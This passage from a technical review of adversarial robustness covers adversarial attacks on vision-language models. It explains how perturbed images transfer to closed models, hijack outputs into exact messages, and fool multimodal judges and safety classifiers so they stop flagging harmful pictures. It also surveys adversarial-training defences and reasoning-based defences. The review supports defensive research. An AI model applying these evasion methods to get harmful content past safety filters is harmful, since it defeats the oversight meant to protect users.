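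The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched an individual participant's 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants' answers matched 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not match participants more often.

All 21 networks had undergone adversarial training, so the experiment cannot show whether that training brought them closer to people than ordinary networks. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggesting that it does. In that work, people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary network disagreed. The two sets of findings are compatible because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only in small regions around natural images, and the generated pictures lay outside those regions. A network can respond to many of the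 same features as people but place the boundary between two categories differently.

### Small changes with large norms

Norms can also be large for changes that people hardly notice. If the left half of a 32 × 32 RGB picture is black and the right half is white, moving the edge one pixel to the left turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white, so 96 values change by 1. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget, and its ℓ2 size is 9.8, about 20 times the budget of 0.5. A slight rotation of a photograph has the same effect along every sharp edge.

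*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example of a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2 distance. Changing every pixel of a digit by the permitted 0.3 leaves the digit readable, but the change has an ℓ2 size of 8.4. An ℓ2 budget large enough to allow this change would also let an attacker turn the 7 into the 9.

Two perturbations of equal ℓ1 size can look quite different, because an attacker can change a few values completely or many values slightly. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value at 32/255 or less. Against ordinary networks, the capped attacks retained a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change in a typical perturbation fell by 80%.

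### Robustness to several norms

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a model sometimes cannot be made robust to several kinds of perturbation at once, even by training against all of them. They used a version of Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from −1 to 1, but can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2, when their means of 0.03 add up to 300.

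If the first attacker perturbs an example of class 1 and the second perturbs an example of class −1, both perturbed examples usually have a strong feature of 1 and weak features averaging −0.03. The two perturbed examples follow the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%.

Small shifts and rotations cause a similar conflict. They can move the strong feature to a position where a classifier cannot distinguish it from the weak ones. A classifier can avoid this by ignoring every position the strong feature might occupy, but then it relies on weak features that ℓ∞ noise can reverse. An attacker who combines a smaller amount of noise with a smaller rotation can do more damage than with the full amount of either alone.

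Results on real images are less extreme. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, networks trained against several attacks usually made 5 to 10% more errors than networks trained and tested on a single attack. Networks trained against only one attack did much worse when the attacker could choose among several, as their CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ attacks did against an attacker who could also use ℓ1.

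Researchers measure robustness to several types of perturbation by union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted type. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40.6% to 47.0%, with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. At each step of PGD, its method compares the best move under each norm and takes the most damaging one. According to *RAMP* (2024), training on the worst perturbation for each image usually gives good union accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, while averaging over the norms does the reverse. *S2O* (2026) reports a new best union accuracy for a small residual network at two sets of budgets.

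Most leaderboards still rank networks under one norm at a time, and the order depends on the norm. In the CIFAR-10 rankings of *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a different model comes first under each of four norms.

### Attackers who do not need to hide

A perturbation has to be invisible only if someone will look at the picture and would object to a visible change. Few attacks meet both conditions. A spammer who writes "st4rt" needs people to be able to read the message, but does not care if they notice the spelling. Someone uploading a banned photograph needs viewers to recognise its subject, but those viewers have never seen the original, so they cannot compare the two. Critics have therefore questioned small-norm perturbations as a model of security since at least 2018, when Justin Gilmer and colleagues raised the issue.

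Outside images, norms have no link with perception. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) treats norms as a stand-in for human perception that researchers adopted for images, and proposes different limits for data such as network traffic. For example, an attacker might have to keep the packet rate within the range already observed for a given class of traffic.

Redgrave and Czajka make the best case that invisibility matters. When a human operator works alongside a model, the operator may notice a visible perturbation, recognize the attack and understand why the model made an error. In this setting, perturbations of 1/255 or 2/255 are more dangerous than those of 8/255, although the standard CIFAR-10 leaderboard tests only the larger size. In their tests on bird photographs, a perturbation of 1/255 reduced an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%.

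## Perturbed images against vision-language models

A vision-language model answers a prompt about an image in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. But it still computes its answer from the pixels through a network with usable gradients, so an attacker can use the same methods as against a classifier and change only the objective.

### Image encoder, connector and language model

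Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, describe a typical vision-language model as three parts that run one after another. If x is the picture and q the prompt, the answer is

y = G(M(E(x)), q).

E is the image encoder, usually a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels cut into patches of 14 × 14 pixels gives 256 vectors. The connector M converts these vectors into a form that the language model G can use, and G then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

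The connector differs between models. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023, a small network maps each patch vector into the space where the language model represents words. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, contrast this with BLIP-2, where a fixed set of learned queries collects information from the patches. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision adds a layer after every four of the language model's original layers, and these added layers let the model use the image vectors as it processes text.

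### How CLIP learns to match pictures with captions

LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, whose output vectors have the same length. Training makes the vector for a picture point in nearly the same direction as the vector for its caption. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity,

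cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

The training program takes a batch of captioned pictures and computes the similarity sᵢⱼ of every picture i with every caption j. Four pairs give 16 similarities, of which four belong to true pairs. For each picture, the loss treats the captions in the batch as classes:

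lossᵢ = −ln( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where τ is a small number that magnifies differences. If there are two captions, with similarities of 0.3 for the right one and 0.2 for the wrong one, and τ is 0.05, the right caption gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A second loss does the same for each caption across the pictures. CLIP is in effect a classifier whose classes are captions, and it is vulnerable to perturbations in the same way.

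LLaVA's developers connected CLIP's encoder to a language model without changing the encoder's weights. Anyone can therefore use the public copy of CLIP to compute a perturbation that alters what LLaVA's language model receives. Other developers train their own encoders, but often on similar images and with a similar loss. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that many fragile features are properties of the images, these encoders should learn many of the same features.

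The overlap is only partial. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on a surrogate, CLIP, and measured how often they made a model's caption wrong, as judged by another model. The success rate was 55.4% with LLaVA, but 41.2% with InternVL3 and 39.0% with Qwen2.5-VL, which are less like the surrogate. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on inputs with almost no content, such as random noise or the average of a whole dataset, and added them to real pictures. These perturbations still fooled the CLIP model used to make them. They also carried over fairly well to a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, but much less well to two models of other designs. Part of an ordinary perturbation therefore probably exploits quirks of the surrogate's family and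 has little to do with the picture.

Models also rely on different parts of an image. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of patches that mattered most to CLIP's encoder with the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA when it generated its answer. Of the patches in either set, 11.2% were in both, about the same as the 11.1% expected from two random selections. Attacks on CLIP transfer to LLaVA, so a perturbation can evidently carry over even when two models rely on different patches.

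### What changes when the output is text

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a vision-language model can describe the same picture correctly in many ways. An attack can therefore make one wording very unlikely without changing the meaning of the answer. For example, the model might say "a puppy in a field" instead of "a dog on the grass." To decide whether an attack worked, some researchers ask the model questions with known answers and measure its accuracy. Others ask it for a description and have a language model judge the description.

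The loss also changes, because the model chooses each token in the light of the earlier ones. For an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, it is

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This loss depends on the prompt, which an attacker may not know when preparing the image. Computing its gradient also requires backpropagating through the whole language model. Llama 3.2 Vision's image encoder has 850 million weights, about a tenth as many as its 8-billion-weight language model, so attacking the encoder alone takes far less computation.

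### Three objectives

The most direct attack lowers the probability of the right answer by maximising L(x + δ, q, y) over perturbations within the budget, as PGD does against a classifier. The attacker needs the weights of the whole model, and the perturbation may not work for a different question.

A second kind of attack ignores the answer and moves the encoder's output away from its output for the clean picture:

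maximise 1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(x)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

This attack needs neither the prompt nor the language model. As in TRADES, the gradient is zero at the clean picture, so the attack has to start from a slightly perturbed one. It also doesn't determine what the language model will output. The model may describe something else, or may still have enough information to describe the picture correctly.

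To choose what the model will seem to see, an attacker picks a target picture xₜ and moves the encoder's output towards the output for that picture:

maximise cos(E(x + δ), E(xₜ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ,

where d is the number of values in the picture. If the attack succeeds, the language model receives vectors like those for the target and describes the target's content. With CLIP as the surrogate, the attacker can replace E(xₜ) with the text encoder's output for a caption. Wang and colleagues note that a target picture gives more concrete visual guidance than a caption but shows only one appearance of the thing, so their attack aims at a weighted mixture of several generated pictures.

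The first objective is the closest to the actual goal for an attacker with full access. The other two suit an attacker without access, because any public encoder can serve as the surrogate.

### White-box results

Attackers with access to a model's weights had strong results early on. Schlarmann and Hein showed in 2023 that ℓ∞ perturbations of 1/255 could control the captions written by OpenFlamingo, an open model, as Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) recount in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. *Image Hijacks*, from the same year as the OpenFlamingo attack, used perturbation limits from 1/255 to 64/255 to make LLaVA output exact messages, with a success rate above 80%. Researchers have also shown that perturbed images can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

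Fox and colleagues' own tests, from December 2025, seem to show much more robust models. They ran untargeted PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, using 500 questions about photographs, and measured the share of correct answers at each ℓ∞ budget:

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
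| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

These figures reflect the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the models. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still answered more than half of the questions correctly. A model can guess some answers without seeing the photograph, but an attacker with complete control of the picture should be able to mislead it on most questions. Llama's accuracy also rose as the budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns among the warning signs of a faulty evaluation. PGD took only five steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained any of the human answers or was contained in one.

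The tests by Fox and colleagues confirm that small perturbations can harm both Llama and LLaVA, but they cannot show which is more robust or how much accuracy would remain under a strong attack. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was relatively robust because its accuracy fell by fewer points at the large budgets. However, at 8/255, Llama lost 23% of its correct answers and LLaVA lost 10%, which reverses the ranking. Llama's accuracy without an attack was also only 42.8%, while Meta reports 75.2% on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues suspect a problem with their set-up.

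### Transfer to closed models

The developers of the best-known commercial models do not publish their weights, so an outside attacker has to use queries or a surrogate model. In 2023, Dong and colleagues used surrogates to make perturbed images that led Google's Bard to give wrong descriptions 22% of the time. The attack succeeded 26% of the time on Bing Chat, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on ERNIE Bot.

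Rates on newer models are higher. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues attacked 24 vision-language models with perturbations computed on three public CLIP models. They perturbed 1,000 pictures from an adversarial-attack competition, each towards an unrelated target photograph. They did not query the models under attack until the perturbations were finished.

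Nie and colleagues extend the third objective. Earlier attacks matched only the output of the encoder's last layer. Nie and colleagues found that several late layers in CLIP's image and text encoders already represent pictures and captions in similar ways, and that some of these layers are more similar across models than the last layer is. Their attack therefore matches the target across a range of late layers. It also moves the picture towards captions of the target and away from captions of the original, and favours perturbations that work about equally well on all three surrogates.

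To judge success, they asked the attacked model to describe both the perturbed picture and the target. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. They tested six models at three ℓ∞ budgets:

| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
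| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok | 57.0% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0% | 71.0% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0% | 67.0% | 79.7% |
| Average | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

The first four models are closed. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 have public weights, but the attack did not use them. Across the ten models that Nie and colleagues class as frontier commercial models, the attack averaged 77.1% at 16/255. Across the other 14, it averaged 81.7%, ranging from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA v1.6. M-Attack, an older attack, averaged 36.2% on the ten commercial models with the same surrogates, so the improvement came from the method.

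A description can be rated above 0.5 even if it includes more than the target. The judging model's instructions allow ratings of 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions with the same subject but missing details. When Nie and colleagues perturbed a toy fire engine towards a picture of geese, many models described waterfowl beside a colourful dock or boat, and Gemini described a duck superimposed on a toy-like structure. Success rates fell as the threshold rose and were close to zero for many models at the strictest settings. Even the 0.5 threshold is hard to pass by accident, since the weakest attack in the comparison had an average success rate of only 0.6% on the commercial models.

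At 16/255, the perturbations also lowered six models' average accuracy in answering questions from 60.7% on clean pictures to 16.1%. This 44.6-point drop is about four times the one that Fox and colleagues caused in LLaVA at the same budget, even though they had full access to its weights. The models and questions differ, but this is another sign that the PGD tests missed many perturbations.

Letting a model reason longer before answering did not reliably help. The attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Several of the models in the main results, including the versions of Gemini and Grok, were the lighter ones in their families, and full-sized models may behave differently.

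### Larger budgets and visibility

Most of the headline rates come from a budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and four times the usual one for ImageNet. In Redgrave and Czajka's experiment, people looking for perturbations usually detected ones half that size, so many would probably notice 16/255 too. In Nie and colleagues' attack, pixel values changed by an average of 0.037 at that budget, or about 9/255, which is more than either usual budget allows.

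At 8/255 the average success rate on the six models was 47.7%, still higher than M-Attack's 39.7% at 16/255. Nie and colleagues report no results at 4/255. Their rates at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests they used only about 100 pictures at those budgets. The evidence for transfer to current commercial models is therefore strong for faint but visible perturbations and much weaker for invisible ones.

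Untargeted attacks need smaller changes because any wrong description will do. Zhang and colleagues used the second objective with three CLIP surrogates and made captions wrong on 80.0% of pictures with GPT-4o, 66.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% with GPT-5.4. Their stated budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture. The method allows every pixel 1.6/255 and distributes the rest according to how relevant each region is to a caption, so a pixel with three times the average relevance can change by 20.8/255. An older attack, which succeeded on 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7% of pictures, is fairer to compare with the classic budgets because it kept every pixel within 8/255.

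### Models used as judges

Developers increasingly use vision-language models to score images generated by other systems, for instance on how well an image matches its prompt or whether it is safe to publish. A perturbation that raises these scores could distort a leaderboard or get a banned image past a filter. Wang, Pang and colleagues tested this in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (June 2026), using perturbations of up to 8/255.

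Their attack raises the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows certain things. It also moves the model's internal values towards those for pictures with high scores. With full access to the judge, it produced these average scores out of 100:

| Judge | What it scored | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | match with text, from the probability of "Yes" | 63.0 | 98.6 |
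| LLaVA-1.5-7B | match with text, rated directly | 84.3 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | match with text, from the probability of "Yes" | 75.4 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | match with text, rated directly | 83.4 | 94.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | safety of unsafe pictures, rated directly | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | safety of unsafe pictures, rated directly | 27.9 | 83.3 |

The adversarial perturbations raised Qwen's safety ratings the most, while random noise raised them only to 33.1. LLaVA's ratings barely changed, but they were already unreliable, since it gave unsafe pictures 78 out of 100 without any attack. Dedicated safety models are vulnerable too. In Meta's tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, PGD at 8/255 raised the model's misclassification rate on harmful content from 21% to 70%.

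Perturbations computed on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model also raised the scores given by a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, by between 3.6 and 11.4 points, but they raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.22, 0.70 and 0.02 points under three rating prompts. Gains of less than one point out of 100 are too small to matter and could easily be chance, though Wang and colleagues count them as successful transfer. The perturbations came from a single surrogate model, and GPT-5 had already rated the clean pictures at about 80, which left less room for its scores to rise.

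Closed models are still vulnerable when used as judges, though. Nie and colleagues asked two of them to flag pictures of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the unperturbed pictures but only 9.1% of the perturbed ones, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models often justified their verdicts by describing a harmless scene. The attack changed the verdicts by changing what the pictures seemed to show, without trying to control the score directly.

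### Changing the apparent content and dictating a text

Nie and colleagues' attack gives a picture an internal representation like that of a target picture, but doesn't specify the words a model should produce, so each model describes the target's content in its own way. When they perturbed a picture of an ostrich towards one of people riding an elephant, every model shown mentioned the elephant and its riders, but some added a river, a jungle or a wooden platform. The perturbation only has to carry over a rough meaning, which models trained on captioned pictures represent in partly similar ways.

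To make a model output an exact message, a perturbation has to control the probability of each token in turn. Those probabilities depend on the connector, the language model and the prompt, all of which vary between systems. Small errors also accumulate. If each token of a 50-token message has a 90% chance of being correct, the whole message has only about a 0.5% chance. A perturbation meant to produce a description is less constrained, because the description can be worded in many ways.

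Wang and colleagues also argue that longer target texts are harder to reproduce exactly, even with full access to the model, because the gradient has to account for more tokens at once. The output then tends to resemble the target in meaning without matching its words, so their attack aims for the single word "Yes". Longer exact messages are still possible on a known model, as *Image Hijacks* showed with LLaVA, so transfer seems to be the main obstacle.

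There is little direct evidence on this point. Wang and colleagues also tested an attack that maximises the probability of a complete reference text. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores for matching pictures with text by 2.0 to 11.3 points, but changed GPT-5's by −2.3 to +0.2 points. Their "Yes" attack hardly changed GPT-5's scores either, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of targeting a complete text. A fairer test would compute both kinds of perturbation on the same surrogates, with the same budget, and try them on the same closed models.

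## Adversarial training of vision-language models

A model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes, so adversarial training must compare its output with something other than a class label. Developers have kept the min-max formulation and changed the loss inside it. Most train only the image encoder, because the perturbation enters the model there and the encoder is much smaller than the language model.

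### Class names as captions

CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting pictures into categories that nobody trained it to recognise. The user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses the text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's.

Ordinary adversarial training destroys this ability because it breaks the match between pictures and texts, as the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains. Mao and colleagues designed TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training, 2023) to preserve the match. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write its loss for a picture x of class y as

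L(φ, x + δ, y) = −ln( exp(cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(tₖ))) ),

where φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and tₖ the text for class k. PGD searches for the perturbation δ that maximises this loss, and training adjusts φ to lower it. The text encoder stays fixed. This is PGD training with similarities to ImageNet's thousand class texts as the scores.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the loss. It involves only the ImageNet texts, so training can distort how the encoder represents anything else. It also uses cosine similarity, which does not depend on a vector's length. If training changed an output from (3, 4) to (30, 40), the loss would stay the same, but LLaVA's connector uses the raw numbers and would receive values ten times as large as those it was trained on.

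### Keeping the original encoder's output

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains a new encoder φ to minimise

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂² over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

averaged over the training pictures. The new encoder's output on a perturbed picture has to stay close to the original encoder's output on the clean one.

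The same loss keeps the new encoder compatible with the rest of the model. The clean picture is one of the permitted inputs (δ = 0), so the squared distance between φ(x) and φ₀(x) cannot exceed the maximum over all permitted inputs. If that maximum is small, the connector and language model receive nearly the same vectors as before, and a developer can swap the encoder without retraining them. The new encoder also remains usable for zero-shot classification. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that the similarity between a picture and any text changes by at most 2/‖φ₀(x)‖₂ times the distance between the two encoders' outputs. For an original vector of length 10 and a distance of 1, the change is at most 0.2.

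Training took two passes through ImageNet with ten steps of PGD, about 0.2% of the computation OpenAI used to train CLIP. The table gives average accuracy on 13 zero-shot datasets, then results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder on captioning (COCO) and question answering (VQAv2). The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100.

| Encoder and training budget | Classification: clean | 4/255 | Captions: clean | 4/255 | Questions: clean | 4/255 |
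|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on clean pictures. Under attack at 4/255, it does clearly better only on captions. Both methods reduce performance most on tasks unlike ImageNet classification. With the 4/255 version of FARE, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite photographs and from 37.1% to 27.6% on questions about text in pictures. LLaVA also became more likely to report objects that were not in the picture.

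The encoders did much better against attacks that try to make the model output an exact message. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six messages, including "Sell your stocks", on 25 pictures each. With perturbations of 2/255, the attack succeeded every time against the original encoder, but it never succeeded against either encoder trained at 4/255, even with perturbations of 4/255.

### Adversarial training from the start

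Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, suspected that training briefly on ImageNet makes the encoder overfit to it. They instead trained a new CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on perturbed pictures from the web. They used CLIP's usual contrastive loss, and used PGD to find perturbations that make pictures match the wrong captions. They froze the text encoder, which they had already trained on clean data.

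ΔCLIP's training began with small images and weak attacks to save computation. The model trained on about 5.1 billion samples at 112 × 112 pixels with two steps of PGD, then 512 million at 224 × 224 with three steps, and finally 128 million at 336 × 336 with four. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPUs and used over 2,000 times as many image samples as FARE.

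Wang, Xie and colleagues built ΔLLaVA by connecting ΔCLIP to a language model in the usual way. As a second defence, they then trained the whole model on images perturbed to make it predict the wrong next token, which produced Δ²LLaVA. This second stage took a day and a half on 32 GPUs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When they tried it on a LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, training collapsed.

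| Model | Captions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | Questions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA, FARE at 4/255 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA, 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA, 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

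Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. The second defence helps mainly at a perturbation size of 8/255, where it also lowers clean question-answering accuracy by 5.3 points.

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP reached 74.8% accuracy on clean images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255, where FARE scored 35.4% and TeCoA 42.5%. The best classifier in RobustBench's ImageNet table scores about the same, 59.7%, but ΔCLIP was tested on only 1,000 images and against only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The gain was largest on photographs of car models, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0% under attack and FARE scored 12.7%. On satellite photographs, ΔCLIP scored only 5.0%.

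ΔCLIP is a larger network than the others, takes larger images and was trained on different data, including computer-written captions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training from the start. These differences also affect the clean scores. ΔLLaVA scores higher than the original LLaVA on clean questions in the table, but slightly lower, 75.9% to 76.6%, when the original also gets an encoder for larger images. An undefended encoder with ΔCLIP's size and training data might score higher still, so it is unknown how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

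### Captions added to the FARE loss

Few developers can afford to train CLIP again, and work on cheaper fine-tuning has continued. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combined FARE's loss with one based on full captions. Their method, DAFT, minimises

max(s⁻ − s⁺ + 0.2, 0) + 0.5·‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂²,

where s⁺ is the perturbed picture's similarity to its own caption and s⁻ its similarity to the closest wrong caption in the batch. If s⁺ is 0.25 and s⁻ is 0.20, the first term is 0.15. It reaches zero only when the right caption leads by 0.2. PGD maximises the same total.

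Wang, Zhang and colleagues retrained the rival methods on the same captioned images. At 4/255, LLaVA's caption score was 48.1 with DAFT and 45.2 with FARE, and its accuracy on questions was 34.5% with DAFT and 33.0% with FARE. On clean images, DAFT had a lower caption score than FARE (105.3 versus 107.8) and lower accuracy (66.7% versus 67.6%). The gains are small, and most of the robustness comes from the FARE term. At 2/255, average zero-shot accuracy was 37.7% with the FARE term alone, 33.7% with the caption term alone and 38.9% with both.

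Other methods that use richer text to guide the image encoder include *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026). TeCoA, FARE, ΔCLIP and DAFT all leave the text encoder unchanged, so they do not protect against an attacker who changes the text. Schlarmann's group and Wang, Xie and colleagues both leave that threat to later work.

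### The strength of the tests

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the complete model, not just the encoder. They ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD several times, each time with a different correct caption or answer as the label, and set aside each picture once its score had dropped far enough. They then attacked the remaining pictures using more precise arithmetic, which made the attack slower but stronger, and added targeted attacks for questions. Together, these attacks reduced the original LLaVA's accuracy on questions to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Fox and colleagues' simpler PGD had left a larger LLaVA mostly accurate at twice that budget. The number of steps also matters, since attacks that make a model output a chosen message needed up to 10,000 steps and were much less successful with 500.

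These are strong white-box tests, and the later papers reused them. They are adaptive in the limited sense that the gradient passes through the defended encoder and the language model. The defences add no random step or other component that would obstruct the gradient, so gradient masking is less likely than in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. But none of the three groups reports a gradient-free attack on the complete model, or an attack designed around its own loss. An obvious attack of the second kind would look for changes in the encoder's output that are small in ℓ2 distance but have a large effect on the language model.

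The evidence for robustness to transferred perturbations is weaker. Perturbations computed on another model with the original CLIP encoder cut LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, but had no visible effect when LLaVA used a FARE encoder. However, that other model was undefended, and Madry et al. (2018) found that perturbations from a second robust network reduce a robust classifier's accuracy far more than those from an undefended one.

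Adversarial training also protects less well against perturbations larger than those used in training. When Wang, Xie and colleagues raised the perturbation budget to 16/255, the largest that Nie and colleagues used against closed models, the FARE model output the attacker's exact message in 65.0% of trials and the strongest Δ²LLaVA did so in 3.3%.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Adversarial training has to anticipate the kind of change an attacker will make. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested a defence that doesn't require this. They let the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini use more computation before answering, with no adversarial training for the tasks.

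Longer reasoning worked well against many text attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. The attack's success rate approached zero with enough reasoning. Reasoning helped less when the rules were ambiguous, as with requests for information that has both harmful and harmless uses.

An attack with "soft tokens" is the closest text equivalent of an image perturbation. The attacker uses gradients to choose the vectors that represent words, and these vectors need not match any real word. When the vectors could have any length, attacks with a few of them succeeded almost every time. When their length was capped, more reasoning helped the model resist, but attacks with enough soft tokens still succeeded quite often.

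Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 with vision on Attack-Bard, a public set of 200 images perturbed by up to 16/255 to mislead Google's Bard. More reasoning lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. Accuracy on the clean images also rose, from roughly 88% to 93%, so the gap between clean and perturbed images hardly narrowed. Because the perturbations were not computed for o1, an attack aimed at it would probably have succeeded more often. More reasoning did not protect GPT-5.5 in Nie and colleagues' tests either.

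McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, proposed that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the perturbed picture. They gave three LLaVA models the Attack-Bard images with 30 possible answers each, and compared direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Clean: direct | Clean: reasoning | Perturbed: direct | Perturbed: reasoning |
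|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Δ²LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning helped the undefended model about half as much on perturbed pictures as on clean ones, while the two robust models gained about equally on both. This pattern fits the proposal, but the difference between gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points on perturbed pictures amounts to only six of the 200 images. The perturbations also had no effect on Δ²LLaVA's direct answers, so its gain shows that reasoning improves its classification but is little evidence about resistance to an effective attack.

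McDonald and colleagues tested this more directly in a white-box experiment. They repeated an instruction to resist manipulation up to five times in the prompt, as a crude way of adding computation, and counted the PGD steps needed to force a wrong answer at 64/255. The average rose from 25 to 63 steps for Δ²LLaVA, but only from 6 to 7 for the undefended model. Slowing an attack doesn't necessarily prevent it, and the experiment's limit of 100 steps is low for an attack on a robust model. Some of the successful perturbations visibly changed the object, turning a sphere into something like a cube, so the answer "cube" was partly right.

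### Are these problems harder than the classifier problem?

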